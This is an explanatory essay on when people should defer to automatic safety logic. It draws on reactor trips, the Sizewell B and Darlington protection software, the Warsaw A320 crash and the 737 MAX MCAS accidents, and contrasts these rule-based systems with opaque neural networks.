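# Deferring to automation: simple safety logic that can be checked and AI judgment that cannot

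## What are trips and interlocks, and what does it mean to defer to one?

Deferring to automation means acting on a machine's output instead of one's own judgment. Industry has long asked this of people who work with safety equipment. Power stations, chemical works, railways and lifts have devices that shut something down, or hold it still, when a measurement passes a limit, and operators are under standing orders not to disable or bypass them. The logic inside such a device is often short enough for one person to read and test completely. People also act on the outputs of advanced AI systems without checking them, but nobody can read the reasons for those outputs in the same way. How far the case for obeying a shutdown device applies to AI depends on why obeying the device makes sense.

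A *trip* is an automatic action that puts a plant or machine into a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit, called the *setpoint*. A system is in a *safe state* when people can leave it as it is without it causing the harm they want to prevent. For example, a lift is in a safe state when it is standing still with the brakes on. An *interlock* blocks an action until stated conditions hold. For example, the interlock on a microwave oven prevents it from starting while the door is open.

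### A pressure trip, from sensor to control rod

In a pressurised water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank of water and steam called the pressurizer keeps that pressure steady. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes how one common design responds when the pressure rises above its normal 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Sprays of cooler water counter small rises, and relief valves open at about 2335 psig. At 2385 psig the reactor trips, and according to the manual the operator cannot block that trip.

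Four transmitters measure pressure in the pressurizer, each with its own wiring and power supply. Each one feeds a bistable, an electronic switch that compares the signal with the setpoint. The bistable keeps a voltage on until the signal reaches the setpoint, when the voltage drops to zero and a relay opens a contact in the logic circuit. Once the contacts of any two channels are open, current stops flowing to a coil in the reactor trip breaker, the breaker opens, and the mechanisms that hold up the control rods lose power. The rods, which absorb neutrons, then fall into the core under their own weight. Two independent sets of logic do this in parallel, each with its own breaker, and opening either breaker is enough to drop the rods. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* gives "reactor trip" and "scram" as the usual names for the result.

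The voltage stays on during normal operation, and switching it off causes a trip. A cut wire or a failed power supply therefore has the same effect as a high reading. The NRC calls loss of input power the most likely way for the system to fail, so the designers made that failure push the plant towards shutdown.

Each of the four channels is either over the limit or under it, so the vote has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible inputs.

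| Channels over the limit | Combinations | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 | No trip |
| One | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 4 | No trip |
| Two | 1+2; 1+3; 1+4; 2+3; 2+4; 3+4 | 6 | Trip |
| Three | 1+2+3; 1+2+4; 1+3+4; 2+3+4 | 4 | Trip |
| Four | 1+2+3+4 | 1 | Trip |

Of the sixteen possible combinations of inputs, eleven trip the reactor and five leave it running. A person can go through every case by hand in a couple of minutes, and a regulator can reasonably demand exhaustive testing of logic this small. The relay version of a whole protection system for a plant with four coolant loops has about 750 relays and 4,000 contacts, by the NRC's count, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. But engineers build much of the system from small votes like this one, and they can check each vote separately.

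Requiring two of four channels to agree balances two kinds of failure. A safety system can fail to act when the plant needs it, which is a *failure on demand* (engineers write its probability as pfd), or it can act when nothing is wrong, which is a *spurious trip*. If, for illustration, each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real pressure rise and a 1 in 100 chance of reading high for no reason, then letting any single channel trip the reactor would miss a real rise only 1 time in 100 million but cause a spurious trip about 4% of the time. Requiring all four would miss a real rise about 4% of the time and cause a spurious trip 1 time in 100 million. The two-of-four vote misses a real rise only when at least three channels fail at once, about 4 times in a million, and trips spuriously about 6 times in 10,000. These figures assume that the channels fail independently, so they would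 not hold if one technician miscalibrated all four in the same way. They also leave out failures of the breakers and rods.

Designers try to prevent spurious trips as well as missed ones. Another reactor design document from the NRC describes a trip on high neutron readings with a built-in delay, so that switching on the detector's power supply does not accidentally shut down the reactor.

An interlock on the pressurizer's relief valves prevents a valve from opening automatically unless a second, separate transmitter also reads at least 2335 psig. Without it, one faulty instrument could open the valve and let coolant escape. Some overrides have interlocks of their own. Operators may block the emergency injection of water that starts at low pressure, because an ordinary cooldown takes the plant through that range. The NRC manual allows this only below 1915 psig, and the block cancels automatically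 when the pressure rises again. So even in a well-run plant, operators may override some protections, but which ones and when has been worked out in advance.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor tripped within seconds, both as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

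About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps. About two and a half minutes later, the operators switched one pump off and cut the other back to a small flow because the water level in the pressurizer was rising fast. Their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the pressurizer while the plant lost coolant through the open valve. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the coolant system held. About half the core melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been minor.

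The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 was more complicated than the account people often give, a worse version of the same story in which operators switched off the safety systems and the reactor exploded. The staff of Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly keep powering equipment as it coasted down after its steam supply stopped. The plant's deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that the test addressed the case of a large pipe break combined with loss of the electricity grid.

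At 14:00 on 25 April the staff isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test procedure required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test, and the plant ran for hours without that system. At 00:43:27 the next morning the staff blocked the signal that would have tripped the reactor when both turbines stopped. They wanted to be able to repeat the test, and the trip would have ended it at the first attempt, because one turbine was already off and the test would stop the other.

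The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the instruments registered a runaway rise in power.

The first international report, in 1986, said that the blocked turbine trip "would have saved the reactor". *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, withdrew that claim. Plant procedures required the block at low power. More seriously, the shutdown rods had a design fault. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The advisers thought that the shutdown itself probably contributed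 decisively to the explosion. An earlier trip would have sent the same rods into much the same core, and according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the only likely effect of blocking it was a 39-second delay.

The IAEA advisers still criticised the staff for disabling protection so lightly, and for altering the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. The staff also broke a limit that did matter, which required a reserve of control equivalent to at least 15 rods. They had withdrawn so many rods that the reserve was equivalent to about 8, according to a calculation made after the accident. No trip enforced this limit. The operators had to get the reserve figure from a computer some 50 metres from the control desk, which took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements, and nobody had explained to them why the figure was important for safety.

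Three Mile Island is good evidence for leaving automatic protection alone, because the automatic response was right and the operators had reasonable but mistaken grounds for overriding it. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence for this than its reputation suggests, because obeying a trip helps only if it leads to a safe state, and at Chernobyl that night it did not.

### Deference and warrant

*Deference* means going by the machine's output when you have no view of your own or disagree with it. An operator who sees the pressure climbing and decides to shut down, then finds that the trip has already shut the plant down, has not deferred. The operators at Three Mile Island disagreed with the automation and acted on their own view, so they did not defer either. Where operators cannot block a trip, the designers and regulators deferred in advance for everyone when they did not provide a switch to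 block it.

*Warrant* is what makes deference justified rather than merely lucky. It depends on what people had good grounds to believe beforehand, so a single outcome, good or bad, tells us little about whether deference was warranted. Suppose two transmitters fail and read high on the same night that a pipe is about to burst for unrelated reasons. The trip saves the plant by coincidence. If another trip turns out to be spurious and the plant loses a day's output, obeying it was still the right policy.

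Operators have good grounds for deferring to the pressure trip. People can check its rule in every case, and well-understood physics connects the measured pressure to the harm. The most likely failures lead to shutdown, and a needless shutdown does far less harm than a ruptured coolant system. A rule worked out calmly in advance can also be better than a judgment formed in two minutes among alarms. An operator will occasionally know better than the trip. But operators can also wrongly think they know better, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, and if they cannot reliably tell the difference, always obeying the trip can still be the better policy.

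Only the first of these reasons concerns whether anyone can read the logic. The others concern the plant, the costs and the people. This difference will matter when a system whose logic nobody can read replaces the relays.

### A rule that nobody can read

A large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by stored parameters, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple fixed function. It repeats this arithmetic through many layers to produce an output. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets the parameters by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce the errors on a large number of examples.

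Publishing a network's file lets anyone read every parameter and, in principle, redo the sums by hand, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the answer is correct. Repeating the arithmetic would only reproduce the output, mistakes included. In the relay circuit, an engineer decided that an open contact 1 means channel 1 has reached 2385 psig or has failed, but nobody gave a meaning to the ten-billionth parameter of a network. A system is *opaque* in this sense if people cannot follow its route from input to output well enough to judge whether it is right.

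The number of possible inputs is only part of what makes a network hard to check. A text of 1,000 word-fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000 to the power 1,000 different forms, a number about 4,700 digits long, so no one can test them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers also has too many inputs to test one by one, but engineers trust it because they can follow the rule for addition and reason about every case together. A network's user has no such rule to follow and no short table that lists every case.

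Ordinary software is already harder to check than a simple trip. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) points out that discrete logic is discontinuous, which limits what a successful test can establish about future behaviour. It concludes that people must assume design faults even in surprisingly small programs. The two-of-four vote is also discrete logic, but it has only sixteen cases, so engineers can test them all. Still, somebody wrote the instructions in a conventional program for a purpose, and another person can question them line by line, whereas nobody wrote the parameters of a trained network that way.

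### Before acting, after acting, or never

If people cannot inspect the system, they may still be able to inspect its output. Whether they can do so in time varies widely from task to task.

Sometimes an error is *checkable before acting*. If a network proposes two factors of a large number, multiplying them shows at once whether they are right, however it found them. The network's opacity matters little, provided that somebody does the multiplication.

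Other errors are *checkable only after acting*. If a network predicts that a pump will last until the next scheduled repair, operators can find out whether it was right only by keeping the pump running. The result can inform later decisions, but if the pump fails, the harm depends on what it was cooling.

Some errors can never be checked. If an operator shuts down a process because a network warned of an explosion, and no explosion follows, nobody can check whether one would have happened otherwise. The cause of a disaster that does happen can also remain uncertain. The IAEA advisers had years of analysis and the plant's own recordings, but they accepted that nobody may ever know for certain whether their version of the Chernobyl accident was correct.

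The boundaries depend on the checker as well as the task. With more time, better instruments or a second expert, people can catch errors that would otherwise surface too late.

When the pressure trip acts, the operator has no time to check anything. But the operator can rely on other people, who checked the rule months or years earlier for every combination of inputs it could receive. Nobody has done an equivalent check of a large neural network, which raises the question of whether the reasons for obeying the trip also apply to the network.

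## How is the logic of a simple trip checked?

Checking a trip begins before the design, when safety engineers decide what it must do. They list the faults that could start an accident, such as a stuck valve or a burst pipe, estimate how often each might occur, and work out how the plant would respond. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a nuclear plant in Britain needs safety systems against every fault expected more often than once in 100,000 years. To set a pressure trip, the engineers start from the highest pressure the coolant system can safely take, then subtract allowances for instrument error and for the rise in pressure while the breaker opens and the rods fall. The setpoint must be no higher than the result.

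The result is a *specification*, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, which people later use to check it. These checks cannot show that the specification is wrong. If the coolant system could safely withstand only 2300 psig, a circuit that always tripped at 2385 psig would pass every test and still leave the plant unprotected.

Designers then turn the specification into a circuit, and other engineers review it. For the two-of-four vote, a reviewer can trace the wiring for each of the sixteen combinations and then check what happens when a part breaks. A cut wire counts as a vote to trip. If a contact welds shut, that channel can never vote to trip, so a trip then needs votes from two of the other three. Relays and switches break in a few familiar ways, so the reviewer can go through the possible failures part by part.

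Next, testers who did not design the trip should set up each of the sixteen combinations and see whether the breaker opens. Under *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, people who took no part in specifying or designing a computer-based system should test it against its specification before installation. After installation, people who took no part in its specification, design or manufacture should devise a demonstration that it works with the plant. A separate team, independent of the suppliers, should examine the finished software.

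A relay that worked on the day of installation can stick a year later, and nobody will notice until it has to operate. Technicians therefore repeat some tests, called *proof tests*, throughout the life of the equipment, typically every two or three months in the nuclear industry. Suppose a contact sticks on average once in 100 years. With a test every three months, a stuck contact goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is about 0.01 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 1 in 800. With a test once a year, the chance rises to 1 in 200.

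Proof tests can also catch what people have done to the equipment since the last test. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of household fuses, which fail by themselves perhaps once in a million years or less. People fit the wrong fuse, or replace it with copper wire, about once in a thousand years, so a more reliable fuse would hardly make the house safer. A proof test will not find a design mistake that the original tests missed, because it repeats tests that the equipment has already passed.

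The operator on shift has usually done none of this work. Safety engineers wrote the specification, reviewers and testers checked the equipment against it, technicians signed for the last proof test, and a regulator examined the evidence. The operator knows about these checks from training and paperwork. An operator who defers to a relay is therefore also relying on these people, and simple logic won't help if the technicians signed for a test they never did.

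### When testing is enough

Four pressure channels protect a reactor against one faulty transmitter, but a mistake in the design could be present in all four. This matters most when the channels run identical software, because a reading that defeats one copy will defeat them all. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is guidance for the agency's own staff on judging whether an applicant has dealt with shared defects of this kind in digital equipment. It allows a reviewer to drop such a defect from further consideration on the strength of testing alone, provided that the tests cover:

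- every possible combination of inputs, in every possible sequence
- for continuously varying inputs, such as pressure, every combination over the whole operating range, plus defined readings beyond either end
- every path that the logic can take
- every transition between operating modes

Testers must also compare every output in every case with results they wrote down beforehand. They must look for spurious trips as well as missed ones, and the system they test must accurately represent the one the plant will install. They may leave out an unused input only if the system can force it to a defined safe state.

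Testing literally "every possible sequence" would never end, because a sequence can be any length. The two-of-four vote has sixteen possible inputs, so there are over a trillion possible sequences of just ten inputs. Testers who can read the circuit can use fewer tests. Suppose the circuit stays tripped until an operator presses a reset button. The four channels and the button have 32 combinations, and the circuit has only two conditions, tripped and not tripped. Testing each combination in each condition takes 64 tests, which are enough to establish what the circuit will do in a sequence of any length.

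Even for a very small device, testers can claim to have covered everything only if someone has also read the design and confirmed that the circuit has no other memory. A circuit with a hidden counter that disabled the trip after its thousandth operation would pass all 64 tests.

The NRC accepts that engineers can fully test only a few relatively simple digital systems. An applicant with a more complicated system has to use another method. The applicant can build the channels differently enough that one defect is unlikely to disable them all, add a timer, independent of the software, that puts the equipment into a safe state if the computer stops responding, or show that the plant would survive the failure.

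Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as a system reads more sensors. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a scale of 100 points. It has 100^50 possible inputs, which is a 1 followed by 100 zeros. The table shows how long it would take to try every combination once, at one test a second.

| Sensors | Possible inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
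| 1 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 10,000 | Under 3 hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 4 | 100 million | 3 years |
| 5 | 10 billion | 317 years |
| 50 | 10^100 | Some 10^92 years |

Many of the combinations could never occur in a real plant, but ruling out even 99.9999% of them would still leave the last figure at about 10^86 years. The table also ignores the order and timing of the inputs. Littlewood and colleagues call numbers of this size modest compared with those of some real systems.

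Testing a sample of inputs isn't enough either, because a program that handles readings of 40 and 42 correctly may still fail at 41. Engineers can infer more from a test of a bridge, since one that has carried 10 tonnes will usually carry 5.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the coast of Suffolk in England, has two protection systems of different design, and either can trip the reactor (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*). The primary system runs on computers. The secondary system is hard-wired, so its logic is in the physical circuits and nobody can reprogram it.

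Engineers had sensible reasons for giving up logic they could fully test. Computers can test themselves continuously and calculate quantities that no single instrument measures. Canadian reactors began using computers for trip decisions in the early 1980s. A 1991 review that Littlewood and colleagues cite covered 288 computer-years of operation, and every computer failure in that time was safe, meaning that it made a spurious trip more likely. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four could have prevented a trip the plant needed.

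The primary system at Sizewell B had 100,000 lines of code and about as much configuration data again. The code alone was as long as ten modern novels of about 10,000 lines each, and code is much harder to follow. Littlewood and colleagues remark that often no single person can claim to understand a program completely. Some of the complexity was optional, because the designers wanted a system that they could configure for later plants. This made the software harder to understand and analyse. The original plan was to use a French system, Controbloc P20, but its developers abandoned it after it grew too complex.

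Nobody could test such a program on every input, so its assessors combined several weaker kinds of evidence. They examined the development process and the documents. Analysts used static analysis, which means working out properties of the code without running it. Testers ran the system through simulated emergencies that took about five minutes each on average, which allows thousands of tests but not enough to cover every input.

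The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, responded to the remaining uncertainty by setting a *claim limit*, which restricts how reliable anyone can say a system is. British practice already allowed no claim better than a pfd of 10^-5, or one failure in 100,000 demands, for any set of identical channels, however many there were. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that no one could justify a claim better than about 10^-4, or one failure in 10,000 demands, for software, even if its makers met a demanding list of conditions. It did not think that anyone could demonstrate 10^-5 in practice with the methods then available. Formal methods, which use mathematics to show that a program meets its specification, might have helped, but they were not yet strong enough for industrial use.

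Software may fail far less often than its claim limit, or even be perfect, but the plant's safety must not depend on anyone's believing so. At Sizewell B, the safety case (the argument and evidence that the plant was safe enough to run) needed a pfd of only 10^-3 from the computers, but 10^-4 from the simpler hard-wired system. The hard-wired system's target was ten times stricter, which made sense because people can be more confident that a very simple design is free of certain kinds of mistake. How much protection the two systems give together depends on how likely they are to fail on the same occasion.

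Britain's ONR still treats 10^-4 as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that better software engineering could justify a lower figure. If a claim lacks a robust justification, ONR's inspectors should accept only about 3 × 10^-1, or three failures in ten. Where the most important safety functions need more than one kind of system and one of them uses computers, ONR wants another to work without them.

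Despite these doubts about proving the software reliable, the operators at Sizewell B must defer to the automatic protection. For 30 minutes after it detects a potentially dangerous condition, they cannot stop it from shutting the reactor down. They may take steps known to be harmless, such as switching in another cooling system. The half hour gives them time to find out what is happening. The crew at Three Mile Island had misread the state of the plant within three minutes.

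The designers therefore had to show that the plant would be safe for those 30 minutes without help from the operators. They could not check every case in the primary system, as someone can with a two-of-four vote. Their argument depended instead on modest claims for the software, a second system that did not share its code, and a judgment that people would probably do worse than the automatic systems in the first minutes of an emergency.

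### Darlington

Inspectors in Canada tried to get closer to a complete check. Darlington is a four-reactor plant east of Toronto, and each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator, the fluid around the fuel that slows neutrons down. In 1982 the owner, Ontario Hydro, decided with the regulator's agreement to put all the decision-making logic of both systems on computers (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994, *Case study*). No Canadian plant had done this before.

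The two programs came to about 20,000 lines of code, 7,000 in Fortran and 13,000 in Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility. The designers had made the two systems different so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, still raised concerns about the software in 1987.

The software engineer David Parnas had developed a way to set out in tables what a program should do and what it does. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue that people can accept software in many safety-critical roles if they can systematically compare its behaviour with the engineering specification. The regulator used many of their ideas, and *Documentation for safety critical software*, a report on the method, confirms that it followed Parnas's method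 when assessing the Darlington shutdown software.

As an invented example, suppose a pressure trip takes whole-number readings and should act at 2385 psig or above and clear below 2370. From 2370 to 2384 it should stay as it was, so that it does not flicker on and off. An inspector writes this specification as a table, reads the code to work out what it does in each range, and compares the two.

| Pressure reading | What the specification requires | What the code does |
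|---|---|---|
| Below 2370 | No trip | No trip |
| 2370 to 2384 | Stay as before | Stay as before |
| 2385 | Trip | Stay as before |
| Above 2385 | Trip | Trip |

The programmer has written "greater than 2385" where the specification says "2385 or above". Tests at 2300, 2380 and 2400 would all pass, but the mistake is obvious when the columns are side by side. An inspector can also see that every possible reading falls into exactly one row.

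Four rows replace thousands of separate tests. An inspector can group the readings because the code compares the pressure with a few fixed numbers and treats all readings between one number and the next alike. If the code did something special at 2377, the inspector would see the instruction and add a row. The method works even when there are too many possible inputs to test each one, but only if people can read the code closely enough to divide the inputs into cases.

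That reading takes skilled people a long time, and the regulator did not issue the first licence until 1990. Even then, it was not satisfied with the software as a long-term solution. It gave Ontario Hydro several years to redesign the shutdown systems to make them easier to maintain, according to *Software certification experience in the Canadian nuclear industry*. Maintenance matters because a comparison between code and specification holds only until someone changes one of them. Littlewood and colleagues mention a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but cut off long-distance calls on the eastern seaboard for several hours. They judged that formal verification, which includes Parnas's tables, was very expensive, though not excessively so compared with the usual testing of safety-critical software. But they were thinking of programs designed for verification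 from the start.

Asmis, who had worked with Parnas on the method, later wrote that regulators approving software heavily emphasize testing, systematic inspection, standard processes and qualified people. Testing and inspection examine the program itself, while standard processes and qualified people give regulators reason to expect a good program. Regulators would need these last two less if they could check every case.

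So reactor operators were already deferring to protection software that nobody could check in full. Regulators accepted partial checks but limited what anyone could claim from them, and inspectors could still examine the code line by line. Littlewood and colleagues accepted software on these terms, but they advised against neural networks in systems that must be highly reliable, because people could not readily validate the networks' recommendations.

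## When has checkable logic still been wrong?

Engineers can check a rule against its specification in every case, and the rule can still do harm. There are three gaps that this kind of check leaves open:

- The specification may be wrong. At Chernobyl, the trip inserted the rods as specified, but the rods at first increased the power.
- The sensors may be wrong, so that the rule responds correctly to a false reading.
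- The situation may be one that the rule's authors did not have in mind.

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that mistakes in a computer system's requirements generally have the most serious impact. Short rules that worked as designed contributed to the 1993 Warsaw accident and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank. A pilot and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) confirms that the aircraft was in working order.

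An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so an interlock blocks them until the aircraft has landed.

No sensor measures "landed" directly, so the designers had to define it. The spoilers could deploy if a load of at least 6,300 kg was compressing each main landing gear leg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers could deploy only if both legs were compressed. The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough, regardless of the load. The crew could not override the interlock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

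Other pilots had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, on the approach. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots to their speed in such conditions, and this crew did so. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, over the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched first.

| Time (UTC) | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
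|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg compresses and the interlock releases |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

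At 170 knots the wings were still holding up much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg took nine seconds to compress. The wheels on both sides were not yet turning fast enough to meet the wheel-speed condition, probably because the tyres were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left leg compressed.

When the right landing gear touched down, the aircraft had 2,030 m of runway left. At the average deceleration it later achieved, about 2.1 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 1,820 m to stop, so immediate braking might have been just enough. But the spoilers and reversers take a few seconds to deploy, and at 87 metres a second that delay could have used up the whole margin. The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, with the braking logic as a contributing factor, and thought the crew could still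 have abandoned the landing.

The sensors at Warsaw were accurate, since the left leg was carrying too little weight. The logic met its specification, which treated an aircraft rolling along the runway on one leg as still flying. One could call this a wrong specification or an unforeseen situation. The tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limits, but landing on one leg first is a normal technique in a crosswind.

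The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. It also wanted the operating manual to tell pilots how much extra runway they need if they land fast because of windshear. However, a crew might use an override before the aircraft was down. The Warsaw crew wrongly believed that both landing gear legs were on the runway.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward, which changes how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It relies on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

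The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes the original rule. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack exceeded a limit that varied with speed. It then turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full push took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabilizer. If the measured angle was still above the limit five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

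The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists the other inputs as flap position, airspeed, speed relative to the speed of sound, how fast the nose was rising or falling, and whether the aircraft was in the air. Altitude was not an input, so MCAS could push the nose down just as far near the ground as at cruising height.

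On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A mistake in an earlier repair made the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A proper test after installation should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done one. The photographs the engineer supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. After take-off the stabilizer pushed the nose down three times without any command from the pilots. The captain decided it was a runaway stabilizer, a fault he had a checklist for, and used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. A few minutes later he reconnected the motor and the pushes resumed almost at once, so he disconnected it again and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing he reported disagreements between the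 airspeed and altitude instruments, but not the runaway stabilizer or his use of the switches.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down about 25 times in the last six and a half minutes. For the first five of those minutes, the captain kept bringing it back up with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer's corrections were too short. By the end, the first officer was pulling the control column with a force of up to 46 kg and could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

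On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the flight-control rule that had relied on a single sensor.

| Premise of the original design | What happened on the Lion Air flight | Correction |
|---|---|---|
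| The sensor in use is accurate | It read about 21 degrees too high | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Pilots who use the trim switches will fully undo the push | The first officer undid only part of each push, and MCAS pushed again | MCAS pushes once, and cannot push again until the angle has fallen |
| Pilots can still control the nose with the column | Repeated pushes moved the stabilizer too far | MCAS stops while the column still has enough effect |
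| Pilots will recognise the fault and respond in time | The crew never identified it | Safe flight no longer depends on a prompt response, and pilots get new procedures and training |

A false sensor reading started the sequence, but the specification allowed a single false reading to move the stabilizer repeatedly. The FAA also required Boeing to provide a working alert for when the sensors disagree, and the sensor repair instructions now include an independent final check.

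### Evidence that a premise is false

Engineers could correct the premises one at a time because MCAS was a short, written rule. Investigators could use the recorded data to see which conditions had been true at each moment and work out why the rule had produced each push. By analysing the design, FAA reviewers and Boeing also found a very unlikely failure in the flight control computers that would have required pilots to act quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects this failure and stops the faulty commands.

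Being able to inspect a rule doesn't mean that anyone will inspect it well. Engineers could have seen before the first delivery that MCAS relied on one sensor. *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020), by staff of the US House transportation committee, criticises Boeing for not classifying MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

People can check some of the premises behind a neural network's output too, such as whether the camera lens is clean or the input resembles the training examples. But a neural network has no equivalent of the list of MCAS's inputs and conditions, which lets anyone see that MCAS ignores altitude. People may therefore know that a network's output was wrong without knowing which assumption to correct.

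Operators who know a rule's premises also have a principled ground for overriding it when they have evidence that one of those premises is false. A feeling that the output is wrong is a much weaker ground, since such feelings can mislead people in an emergency. If two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 21 degrees, at least one is wrong, and a pilot has a reason to distrust MCAS that does not depend on how the aircraft feels. If both sensors show a dangerously high angle and the pilot merely feels that the nose is low enough, the pilot should not override MCAS.

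Good evidence against a premise is evidence that would be unlikely if the premise were true. The crew at Three Mile Island might have claimed that the rising water level was such evidence, but the level could also rise during a leak, so the reading did not settle the matter. The captain on the flight to Jakarta had stronger evidence. The pushes stopped when he disconnected the stabilizer motor and resumed when he reconnected it, so he had good reason to think that the automatic trim was at fault.

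A false premise removes a reason for obeying a rule, but it doesn't show that doing the opposite is safe. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX without MCAS, so disconnecting it is reasonable when a sensor fails. If a reactor's pressure transmitters become unreliable, operators no longer know whether the pressure is safe, and shutting down may still be the best choice.

### Hindsight and time pressure

The Lion Air crew were in the air for about eleven minutes, whereas investigators had recordings and months of analysis. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The first officer started reading the airspeed checklist more than a minute after the captain called for it, and controllers gave the crew eight heading changes after the crew reported a flight control problem. The checklist required the crew to compare their airspeed indicators once the aircraft was stable,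 but it never was. The indicators differed by about 15 knots, and only a difference of more than 20 counted as a sign of a fault on the checklist.

Nobody had told the crew about MCAS either, so its logic was opaque to them even though engineers could read it in full. KNKT found that neither the flight crew manuals nor the training mentioned it. Boeing even rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

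The flight recorder stored both sensor readings, which showed that the premise was false: they already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the sensors disagreed, but a software mistake limited the warning to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that option, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

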